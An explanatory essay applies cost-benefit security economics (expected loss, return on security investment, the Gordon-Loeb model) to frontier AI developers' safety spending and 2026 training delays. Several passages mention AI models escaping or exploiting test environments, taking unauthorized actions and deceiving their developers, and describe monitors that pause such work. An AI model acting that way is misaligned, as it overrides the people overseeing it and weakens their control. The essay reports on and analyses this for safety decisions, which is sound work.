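# Cost-benefit limits on safety measures at frontier AI developers and the problem of unbounded harms

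## The argument for a cost-benefit limit on safety measures

A cost-benefit limit is the rule that an organization should keep spending on protection until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. Security managers use it to choose among locks, backups and guards. If it also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, it limits how much they have reason to spend on keeping their models from doing harm. It is harder to say whether the rule does apply to them, because some of the harms these companies describe are far outside the range of losses that security managers normally put a dollar value on.

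*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, delayed the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developer intends. No security incident had forced the delay, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said Anthropic would postpone further if needed. He also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Judging whether six weeks was too short or too long requires some account of the benefits and drawbacks of a seventh.

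"As much safety as possible" does not define how much safety is enough. A developer that followed it literally would never release anything, since another week of testing could always turn up another fault. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", and holds that the right choices can make them very small. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the best practice that Anthropic offers the industry is "still woefully inadequate". The two disagree widely about how much is enough, and an instruction to do everything possible does not resolve their disagreement.

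The instruction gives even less guidance when resources are scarce. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You (2026) in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and it still has to divide that power among competing uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models extra computing power for safety research as coming either from customers or from research on making models more capable. A developer always divides its computing power somehow, even if no one has defended the division. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Safety measures also compete with one another, since an engineer who spends a month hardening the storage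 of model weights can't spend that month testing whether the model helps people make pathogens.

### What developers guard against, and with what

Frontier AI developers train large models, use them internally and sell access to them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* lists five labs at the frontier of AI computing power as of late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

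*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sorts possible harms into four kinds by how they come about. Misuse means that a user deliberately gets the system to do harm, for instance to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment means that the system itself knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, which includes deception and loss of control. Mistakes include cases such as an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line it did not know was faulty. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems when no single one is at fault. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and they think structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply.

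A thief who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or access rules. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All the policies it studied committed developers to securing weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as the models' capabilities grew more dangerous. These capabilities included help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

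A safety measure is anything a developer does to make such harm less likely or less severe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges the company's measures by stage: sandboxes (sealed computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protections against misuse and misalignment once outsiders can use it. Shah and colleagues describe several of the tools. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that score its traffic for signs of harm, restrict a dangerous capability to vetted users, and reduce the number of employees who can access the weights on their own. They can also hire a red team to try to break these protections before others do. Delaying a model, or deciding not to train or release it at all, is also a safety measure.

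These measures all have drawbacks, which take different forms. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Shah and colleagues write that removing a dangerous capability from a model altogether would be ideal, but that this has so far proved technically elusive and may damage legitimate uses too much to be practical.

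### Expected loss and marginal benefit

To compare a measure's cost with its benefit, one needs a figure for a harm that may never happen. Expected loss is that figure. It is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up:

$$E[L] = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the size of loss $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that it occurs in a given period. The marginal benefit of a measure is the fall in expected loss that it brings about on top of whatever is already in place.

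Suppose a leak of customer records would cost a company $10 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. Measure A costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. Measure B costs another $150,000 a year and cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%.

| Decision | Extra cost | Expected loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy A | $100,000 | $400,000 | +$300,000 |
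| Add B to A | $150,000 | $50,000 | −$100,000 |
| Buy A and B as a package | $250,000 | $450,000 | +$200,000 |

Measure A passes easily and measure B fails, but the package still passes. A manager who looked only at the total in the last row would approve both measures and leave the company $100,000 a year worse off than with A alone. A safety programme whose total benefits far exceed its costs can therefore still include a last step that is not worth its cost, so the cost-benefit limit applies to each further step of spending.

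Whether B is worth buying depends heavily on the size of the loss. B costs $150,000 a year and lowers the probability of a leak by half a percentage point, so it breaks even if a leak would cost $30 million. If a leak would cost $1 billion, B would be worth $5 million a year. The rule requires some spending as well as limiting it, so a company that declined to buy measure A would also be breaking the rule.

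The marginal benefit of a safety measure also depends on which other measures are in place. If one filter already stops most harmful requests, a second filter that catches the same requests adds little, even if it performs well when tested alone. Other measures do little unless they are used together, like locks on two doors to the same room, so it makes sense to assess them together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers testing their controls both individually and in combination, since parts that work in isolation may have weaknesses when combined.

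Redwood Research, a group that works on reducing risk from AI, uses similar reasoning. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety (its "safety budget") and picks measures by how much additional safety each provides relative to the usefulness it sacrifices. The developer can gain safety by finding better techniques within the same budget, or by using more of every technique with a larger one. The model ranks measures but takes the budget as given, whereas the cost-benefit limit is meant to determine how large the budget should be.

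Redwood Research also notes that the model does not describe developers acting under pressure from regulators, the public or their own poorly informed staff. Such developers will tend to choose whatever satisfies those groups, which may have little to do with how much risk a measure removes. This makes the model less useful for predicting what developers will do, but the cost-benefit argument is about what they should do.

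### Catastrophic, existential and unbounded harm

The harms in the leak example are modest and can be priced, but developers' own definitions of severe harm start much higher. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting that policy by August 2026, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May of that year, still bases its account of systemic risk on "severe harm". Shah and colleagues also use the term, without giving a number, for incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

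Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of many deaths or many billions of dollars, though the exact threshold varies by definition. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its policy, explicitly included existential risk in catastrophic risk. Used this way, the term covers everything from thousands of deaths to about eight billion, a roughly millionfold range, so an argument that holds for the smallest of these harms may not hold for the largest.

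Harm is unbounded when nobody can justify a finite ceiling on it. People use "unbounded" in at least four senses, which affect the cost-benefit limit in different ways.

A harm may be infinitely bad. Someone who believes that no finite quantity of goods could outweigh human extinction may see extinction this way. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and infinite expected values also raise mathematical problems.

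A harm may instead be finite but have no known ceiling. The estimated loss then depends on the cap the analyst picks. If a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the expected loss is $1 billion with the loss capped at $1 trillion, and $100 billion with the cap at $100 trillion. The higher cap supports a hundred times as much spending on safety without any new evidence about the disaster.

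"Unbounded" can also mean irreversible. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes near this sense. One of its criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", where "irremediable" covers harms that no feasible measure could put right. Irreversible harms can be small. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, but the theft of an obsolete model might do very little damage. Irreversibility removes the chance to correct a mistake, and Shah and colleagues argue that when the harm is also severe, developers cannot wait for it to happen before deciding how to prevent it.

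Finally, a harm may be larger than anyone could compensate. A Lawfare article on liability for AI companies points out that no single firm could pay for a sufficiently catastrophic event, and cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. No company could pay that sum, but it is finite, so an analyst can still multiply it by a probability. Extinction is irreversible and would leave nobody to compensate, but the claim that it is also infinitely bad needs a separate defence.

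### The argument in five premises

The case for the cost-benefit limit has real force. A company that spends $150,000 to prevent $50,000 of expected loss has wasted $100,000 that could have gone to a better safety measure, or to something else that people value. Formal models of security investment turn this thought into equations, but the reasoning fits in a few lines:

1. The benefit of a safety measure is the expected loss it prevents.
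2. The decision-maker can count all the costs of the measure in the same unit as its benefit.
3. The decision-maker counts every loss, whoever bears it.
4. Every loss has a money price.
5. The expected loss is finite, and the decision-maker can estimate it.

Therefore a developer should stop spending on safety at the cost-benefit limit, where the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

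Under this conclusion, the right amount to spend on safety can still be large. Suppose a measure lowers the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. By the same arithmetic that rejected measure B, it is worth up to $500 million a year. A person can therefore accept all five premises and still think developers spend far too little on safety. Anyone who thinks the rule is wrong in principle has to say which premise fails. Each premise is examined in the following sections.

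Premise 1 treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $100,000, so a decision-maker who would pay more than $100,000 to avoid that risk departs from the premise. It also gives no separate weight to the good a measure does by setting an example. Amodei claims that responsible practices at Anthropic spread to competitors, partly because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic. Under premise 1, that effect counts only to the extent that it prevents losses elsewhere, and someone has to estimate those prevented losses.

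The costs in premise 2 are both direct and indirect. The direct cost of a measure is the money, staff and computing power it uses. Its indirect cost is whatever the developer and everyone else give up because of it, such as a later release, slower research or a legitimate request that the model refuses. In the leak example, both measures had only direct costs, whereas nearly all of the cost of Anthropic's six weeks was indirect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, counts forgone benefits to humanity among the costs of not building AI at all, and anyone who includes those benefits in the cost of a delay has to quantify them.

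Premise 3 requires the expected loss to be the social loss, meaning the whole harm, whoever bears it. The $10 million in the example might be only the company's private loss, which is what it would lose to legal fees, repairs and lost customers. The social loss also includes what the customers would lose to fraud. Because it is larger than the private loss, it sets a higher limit on spending to prevent the same leak.

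Premise 4 requires a dollar value for a death. Without one, the cost of delaying a product can't be subtracted from the benefit of saving lives, because the two are in different units. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't need such a value because it lists deaths and dollar losses as alternatives, joined by "or".

The leak example also gave the probabilities, which were 5%, then 1%, then 0.5%. A company with years of records on similar leaks might be able to make tolerable estimates like these. For severe harms from AI, developers face what Shah and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which they must prepare measures before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make the measures necessary. Premise 5 requires a usable number even then, and the number must be finite. The first two senses of "unbounded", infinite value and the missing ceiling, bear on whether it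 is finite.

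## Expected loss and the proportionality rule in security management

In *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, told federal agencies to adopt a protective measure for their computer rooms only if its annual cost was less than the expected annual loss it removed. The Bureau conceded that this might seem obvious, but added that managers often called for a measure because they believed from experience that it was a good idea, without first analysing the risk.

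NIST kept the rule in its 1995 handbook and widened the list of costs. Its chapter *Elements of Computer Security* counts slower systems, retraining and lower morale as well as the purchase price, and warns that administering an access control system often costs more than the system itself. NIST advises against any solution that costs more, "directly or indirectly, than simply tolerating the problem".

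O'Reilly's *Proportionality*, a chapter in the handbook *Security from First Principles*, illustrates the rule with a $100 bill. Spending $1,000 to secure the bill is a bad idea, while spending $25 could be good security even if a thief later takes it. Neither a theft nor a year without one therefore proves whether the owner spent enough.

NIST's wording compares the total cost of the controls with their total benefit. In the leak example, measures A and B together would pass that test, even though B costs more than it saves. In *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), the Bureau had already told agencies to compare the additional loss each measure prevents with that measure's share of the cost. In its worked example, a $10,000 measure adds only $6,000 in savings when used alongside a $17,000 measure. The Bureau still allowed managers to buy the extra protection where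 they judged it necessary.

### Annualised loss expectancy and return on security investment

Annualised loss expectancy (ALE) is expected loss expressed per year. For one kind of event it is

$$\text{ALE} = I \times F$$

where $I$ is the damage from one occurrence and $F$ is the expected number of occurrences a year. In the Bureau's 1974 example, power cuts delay the work of a computer centre. A one-hour delay costs $3,000 and a full day costs $260,000. Weighting four lengths of delay by their yearly probabilities gives an ALE of $38,860. The full-day delay has only a 9% chance of happening, but it accounts for $23,400 of the total.

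The Bureau treated fire in the same way:

| Fire | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fire in the computer area | 10% | $97,000 | $9,700 |
| Major fire in the building | 5% | $137,000 | $6,850 |
| Total loss | 0.05% | $6,685,000 | $3,342 |

By this measure, the fire that destroys everything matters about a third as much as the minor one. ALE does not distinguish between frequent small losses and a rare large one. An agency could pay for a minor fire from its ordinary budget, but a loss of $6.7 million in one day might stop its work altogether. Premise 1 of the cost-benefit argument also leaves out this difference.

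In 1979 the Bureau told analysts to round their estimates of damage and frequency to scales that rose by a factor of about ten at each step, because estimates within an order of magnitude were accurate enough in most cases. The damage scale stopped at $100 million and the frequency scale at once in 300 years. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, hundreds of billions of dollars, is thousands of times higher than the top of that damage scale. The formula still works for larger harms, but the same rounding error involves much more money. Preventing a $500 billion disaster is worth at most $500 million a year if its yearly chance is 0.1%, and at most $5 billion a year if the chance is 1%.

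Return on security investment (ROSI) turns the comparison into a percentage. The FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction* gives the traditional formula as

$$\text{ROSI} = \frac{\text{ALE} \times M - C}{C}$$

where $M$ is the share of the annual loss that the measure removes and $C$ is its cost. Measure A in the leak example removes 80% of a $500,000 expected loss for $100,000, so its ROSI is 300%. Measure B, added to A, has a ROSI of −67%.

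ROSI does not measure scale. A $1,000 lock that prevents $10,000 of expected loss has a ROSI of 900%, three times that of measure A, but its net benefit is only $9,000, compared with $300,000 for measure A. A manager who bought only high-ROSI measures would spend too little, because the cost-benefit limit is the point where the ROSI of the next dollar falls to zero.

The name is also misleading, because security earns no revenue. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes security as loss prevention in *Investing in Security for ROI?*. Nobody can observe the breaches a measure prevented, so $M$ is partly guesswork. Infosecurity Magazine's *An introduction to return on security investment* quotes ENISA's warning that people can easily manipulate the calculation to justify a decision they already favour.

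### The Gordon-Loeb model

ALE and ROSI evaluate a measure that someone has already proposed. To find the best amount to spend, an analyst also has to know how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models that relationship for a firm protecting one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan.

1. A breach would cost the firm $\lambda$ dollars, and the probability that someone attempts one is $t$. Gordon and Loeb combine the two as $L = t\lambda$.
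2. Without further spending, an attempt succeeds with probability $v$, the vulnerability. The expected loss is then $vL$.
3. The firm spends $z$ dollars, which lowers the probability of success to $S(z,v)$, the breach function.
4. The net benefit of the spending is $[v - S(z,v)]L - z$.
5. The net benefit is greatest at the spending level $z^*$ where

$$-\frac{\partial S(z^*,v)}{\partial z}\,L = 1$$

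This equation expresses the cost-benefit limit. The left side is the expected loss that the last dollar spent prevents, and the right side is that dollar.

Gordon and Loeb place three conditions on the breach function. Information that nobody can breach stays safe at any level of spending. If the firm spends nothing, the vulnerability stays at $v$. Each additional dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before, and enough spending can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero.

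One family of functions that meets these conditions is

$$S(z,v) = \frac{v}{(\alpha z + 1)^{\beta}}, \qquad z^* = \frac{(v\alpha\beta L)^{1/(\beta+1)} - 1}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how productive the spending is. Suppose that $L$ is $10 million, $v$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is one per million dollars and $\beta$ is 1. The expected loss before any spending is $5 million, and the best amount to spend is $\sqrt{5} - 1$ million dollars, or about $1.24 million.

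| Spending | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus remaining loss | Loss prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.00 million | $5.00 million | $5.00 |
| $0.5 million | $3.33 million | $3.83 million | $2.22 |
| $1.24 million | $2.24 million | $3.47 million | $1.00 |
| $2 million | $1.67 million | $3.67 million | $0.56 |
| $4 million | $1.00 million | $5.00 million | $0.20 |

A firm that spent $4 million would remove 80% of the risk and be no better off than if it had spent nothing. The best amount to spend is 24.7% of the original expected loss, which leaves almost half of that loss in place. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a firm whose expected loss was $1 million or less should spend nothing more.

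Gordon and Loeb's second family, $S = v^{\alpha z + 1}$, describes information that becomes very expensive to protect once it is highly vulnerable. Their example is a firm trying to sell a business unit, where the news can leak through so many people that monitoring them all may cost too much. In one numerical case with $L$ at $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. A large expected loss therefore doesn't justify spending unless the spending reduces that loss enough.

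### The 37% bound and its critics

Gordon and Loeb next asked how large the best spending could be as a share of the expected loss $vL$. For the first family, the largest possible share is

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}\right)^{\beta+1}$$

In the first family, the optimal spending is at most 25% of the expected loss when $\beta$ is 1 and about 35% when $\beta$ is 10. This maximum approaches $1/e$, or about 36.8%, as $\beta$ grows. In the second family, the share is $\ln x / x$, where $x = -\alpha v L \ln v$, which also peaks at $1/e$. In both families, then, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without the extra spending.

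The result became a general rule among practitioners. Shostack + Friends' *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006), a post on a security blog, summarised it as advice not to spend more than 37% of an expected loss. Gordon and Loeb's claim was narrower, because they left open whether the bound holds for other breach functions and assumed that the firm already has basic security, so new spending brings no fixed cost. A fixed cost of $F$ raises spending as a share of expected loss by $F/vL$.

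Other breach functions do break the bound. The first counterexamples came from Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, who used, among others, logistic functions, under which early spending achieves little and the risk falls quickly only later. That violates the condition that each dollar does less than the one before. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objected that Hausken had moved too far from the original model, and looked for a counterexample that stayed inside it. He started from

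$$S(z,v) = v\left(1 - \frac{z}{b}\right)^{k} \quad \text{for } z < b$$

with $S = 0$ from $z = b$ onwards, so that $b$ is the price of complete protection. Take an expected loss of $5 million, a $b$ of $6.67 million and a $k$ of 3. The best spending is then $2.22 million, or 44% of the expected loss. As $k$ falls towards 2, the largest share rises towards 50%.

Gordon and Loeb's conditions rule out complete protection, so Willemson adjusted the curve beyond the best spending level to let the risk tail off without reaching zero, which leaves the optimum unchanged. He also showed that dropping a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness lets $k$ approach 1 and the share approach 100%. Each dollar then removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left, so spending remains worthwhile almost to the end.

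The much weaker bound that survives is that no firm in the model should spend as much as its whole expected loss, because it can't prevent more loss than it expects. Willemson also saw no reason to assume that either of the original families describes how risk falls in any real case. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), Gordon and Loeb's own school, reported that researchers had tested the model and "at least partially confirmed" it in several settings. This is modest support from an interested party, and it does not establish a universal 37% ceiling. In 2024 the school wrote that there was no "silver bullet" for deriving the right amount to spend, and fell back on the principle that marginal cost should not exceed marginal benefit.

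### Catastrophic losses in the original paper

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model. They assume that the loss $\lambda$ is finite and smaller than some very large number, and they write that the model is not intended for national or public assets, or for other cases "where a loss could be catastrophic".

Gordon and Loeb exclude immense losses because their model assumes a risk-neutral firm, which considers only expected value. They consider this assumption reasonable for most security decisions but unrealistic for an immense loss, which a decision-maker would pay extra to avoid. They think the best level of spending rises as the firm becomes more risk-averse, but they do not calculate by how much.

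Anyone who cites 37% as a ceiling on what AI developers should spend to prevent mass death is therefore applying the result to a case that Gordon and Loeb ruled out. The model gives no support for stopping at 37%, though this doesn't prove that developers should spend more. The general cost-benefit limit still applies, since it does not depend on a particular breach function.

However, Gordon and Loeb's reason for the exclusion is also an objection to premise 1, which assumes risk neutrality for losses of every size. A defender of the premise can reply that a society should be less averse to a given loss than one firm, because it spreads the loss over many people. That reply works well for a $10 million leak but badly for a disaster that hits everyone at once, because nobody is left outside it to share the loss.

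### A developer's own model weights

A developer's weights are the easiest of its assets to fit into Gordon and Loeb's model. *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm* (Farrow, 2016) includes algorithms and intellectual property among the information sets that their approach covers. The developer still has a working AI model after a thief copies the weights, so its main loss is the profit it would have earned as the only seller. That profit shrinks once a better AI model comes out. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth.

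Suppose that a theft would cost a developer $2 billion in profit, that there is a 50% chance of an attempt in a given year, and that an attempt has a 20% chance of success. The expected loss is $200 million. If the breach function has the first form, with $\beta$ at 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.02 per million dollars, the developer should spend $50 million, which cuts the chance of success to 10%.

The money could pay for hardened storage or for closer checks on who uses the weights. Limiting how many employees have access to the weights might also lower $t$, since Gordon and Loeb note that each employee with access may count as a threat. They also describe a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which nobody can breach or use. A developer that sells access to its model has to keep the weights on running machines, so its strongest protections reduce service and slow research.

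The estimate changes once it includes what a thief might do with the model. Suppose that stolen weights have some chance of leading to a $500 billion disaster, and keep everything else the same:

| Chance that a theft leads to the disaster | Expected loss | Best spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $50 million |
| 0.1% | $250 million | $62 million |
| 1% | $700 million | $137 million |
| 10% | $5,200 million | $460 million |

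The formula still produces numbers, but outside the limits that Gordon and Loeb set for it. The best level of spending varies more than ninefold with the figure in the first column, which nobody has measured, and most of the additional loss falls on people outside the company. The $500 billion is also an assumption, and nobody can complete the table without justifying a ceiling on the losses from a disaster. The developer can still use the first row to protect its own profits, but not to work out how much protection the public needs.

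### Intelligent attackers and missing records

In the model, the chance of an attempt stays fixed however well the firm defends itself. This is true of fires but not of thieves. If a developer hardens its storage, a thief may bribe an employee instead, and an analyst who assumed the thief would keep attacking the storage will have overstated the benefit of hardening it. If the thief gives up, the analyst will have understated the benefit. In another of his papers from that year, Hausken (2006) recommends that firms study attackers as they would business competitors.

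*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds the attacker's decisions to the Gordon-Loeb model. The defender's optimal spending is then generally well above the original model's amount, even though the defender is still risk-neutral. Optimal spending also jumps at certain levels of initial vulnerability, so a small error in estimating vulnerability could lead to a large error in the budget. These results are a serious problem for the 37% figure, but they are compatible with premise 1. The benefit of a measure is still the expected loss it prevents, provided the analyst accounts for the attacker's response when estimating that loss.

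AFCEA, a professional association for communications and electronics, recommends a baseline of controls against attackers of low to moderate sophistication, and extra spending against more sophisticated attackers only for an organisation's most critical functions and data. For the least important data, it advises accepting the risk from sophisticated attackers where protection would cost more than it is worth. A frontier developer's model weights clearly belong with the critical data.

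Missing records are a harder problem. In 1974 the National Bureau of Standards worked through a case in which employees might tamper with payment programs, and estimated the expected fraud at $155,000 a year. It then suggested that the assumptions might be wrong and that further rounds of judgement could lower the figure to $20,000. That would cut the justified budget by almost seven-eighths without any new evidence. The Bureau argued that the exercise was still worthwhile because it showed which programs were most exposed.

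The National Bureau of Standards' 1979 guideline shows how to estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened. Suppose that between a hundred and a thousand people know how to divert payment cheques without being caught. By common sense, the expected frequency is well above once in thirty years and probably well below once in ten days. The Bureau then chooses between once in three years and once in a hundred days, based mainly on how many people know the method. A more formal procedure, later published by NIST in *An Analytical Approach to Cost-Effective, Risk-Based Budgeting for Federal Information System Security* (Lippiatt and Fuller, 2017), combines expert judgements of risk with an agency's goals and the cost of each option to produce a single score of merit. Such methods make judgements consistent and open to criticism, but they don't supply the missing evidence.

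Sparse data is therefore a bigger problem for premise 5, which requires a usable estimate, than for premise 1, because missing records make a measure's benefit harder to know but don't change the benefit itself. An analyst can sometimes avoid part of this problem by working backwards from the measure's cost. In the weights example, $50 million of protection lowers the yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 5%, so it pays for itself if a theft would cost at least $1 billion. A developer may be able to judge whether a theft would cost that much without an exact figure for the loss. It still needs some idea of how much the protection lowers the risk. The method also stops being useful for a harm with no ceiling, because almost any measure that lowers the risk at all would count as worth its cost.

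## Indirect costs of safety measures

When NIST told agencies to count indirect costs, it had retraining and slower computers in mind. For a frontier AI developer, the indirect costs of a safety measure can be much larger than its direct cost. Premise 2 of the cost-benefit argument requires someone to count them all in the same unit as the benefit. A developer will spend too much on safety if it leaves out an indirect cost, and too little if it counts one twice or treats sales that merely move to another company as a loss to society.

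| Kind of cost | What someone gives up |
|---|---|
| Direct | The money, staff and computing power that the measure uses |
| Operational | Quick answers, legitimate requests that the model now refuses, staff time spent on checks |
| Delay | Income and benefits that arrive later than they would have |
| Competitive | Customers, or a technical lead, that pass to a rival |
| Added risk | Safety, where the measure makes some other harm likelier or worse |

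One measure often has several of these costs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting set security criteria. The indirect cost was the features Anthropic gave up. Adding the engineers' salaries as a direct cost would be a mistake, because Anthropic would have paid them anyway.

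### Computing power, refusals and interruptions

Safety work took 6% of research computing power in Anthropic's sample week. Scripps News separately puts safety monitoring at 6% to 12% of computing resources, depending on the task. The two figures measure different things, so both may be right. The 6% is better documented, since the economist Li Gan, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, traces it to Anthropic's own account, which relied on best-effort labels for that week.

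Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its stock market prospectus, according to Wang and Soni, though it called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and their returns unclear. A rough estimate is still possible. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If research took 73%, 6% of that is about 4.4% of the total, or some $440 million of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter. The true figure could be well above or below this, because the 73% includes computing for free users and internal use, and the sample week may not have been typical.

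Operational costs are easier to measure, at least for filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic had trained to stop people from tricking its models into giving dangerous scientific help. The filters increased the computing power needed to answer requests by 23.7% and the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that runs a light filter on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more computing power. This system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline filter in that study.

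On a service with 100 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 380,000 refusals a day, and a rate of 0.05% means 50,000. Some of those refusals are correct. Others take a user a minute to get around by rewording a question, and a few may set a biologist back a week, so the number of refusals alone doesn't measure the loss. As costs fall, a filter that was too expensive to run in 2025 may be worth running a year later even if the danger hasn't changed. A developer that set its cost-benefit limit once and never updated it would therefore soon be spending too little.

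Interruptions are another operational cost. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying model activity, and pause the work automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic has a similar tool that ends a task when a model appears to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment. If each pause cost $300,000 in idle computing power and staff time, and nine in ten alarms were false, each real problem caught would cost $3 million. That would be expensive for stopping a misbehaving script but very cheap for stopping an agent about to break into another company.

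### What the delays of 2026 cost

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The decision costs OpenAI the income the model would have earned beyond what customers still pay for its predecessors, an amount outsiders can't observe.

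More is public about Anthropic, whose six-week delay moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times) reports that the company had also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. In return, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is a poor measure of the benefit, because 18,000 trivial faults may matter less than one serious one.

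Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the setbacks "costly delays". He has also written that Anthropic several times gave up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

The clearest case is Anthropic's delay of Mythos, one of its most capable models. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

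Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check the six-week figure, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

The stock market is also a poor guide to the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have welcomed the delay or thought it trivial, but Tech Trenches points out that a large index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that same day, which forced index funds to buy them.

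Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Alignment and security work are exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He considers a case in which six more generations of Claude lead to extremely capable AI, which would mean a total wait of 84 days.

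Even 84 days overstates the slowdown, because research continues with the previous model. If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster, they can do in 11.7 days what takes 14 days with the old one, so a 14-day wait sets them back by 2.3 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would set them back by 12.6 days. The rule therefore causes little delay while models improve research slowly, and the most delay when self-improvement is fast, which is also when a slowdown is most valuable.

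### How to count a delay

According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage, and so revenue. Delaying a model therefore costs the company money, but multiplying monthly revenue by the length of the delay usually gives the wrong figure.

Suppose a developer delays the release of a model that would earn $1 billion a month for a year by two weeks. If the successor's release date is fixed, the developer sells the model for two weeks less and loses about $0.5 billion. If customers would pay $0.7 billion a month for the older model during the delay, the loss is only $0.15 billion. If every later release also moves back by two weeks, the developer still sells the model for a full year but receives the $12 billion of income two weeks later, which costs about $44 million at a discount rate of 10% a year.

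| Two-week delay of a model earning $1 billion a month | Loss to the developer |
|---|---|
| Successor's date fixed, no income from the older model | $500 million |
| Successor's date fixed, older model earns $0.7 billion a month | $150 million |
| Every later date moves too, no income from the older model | $44 million |

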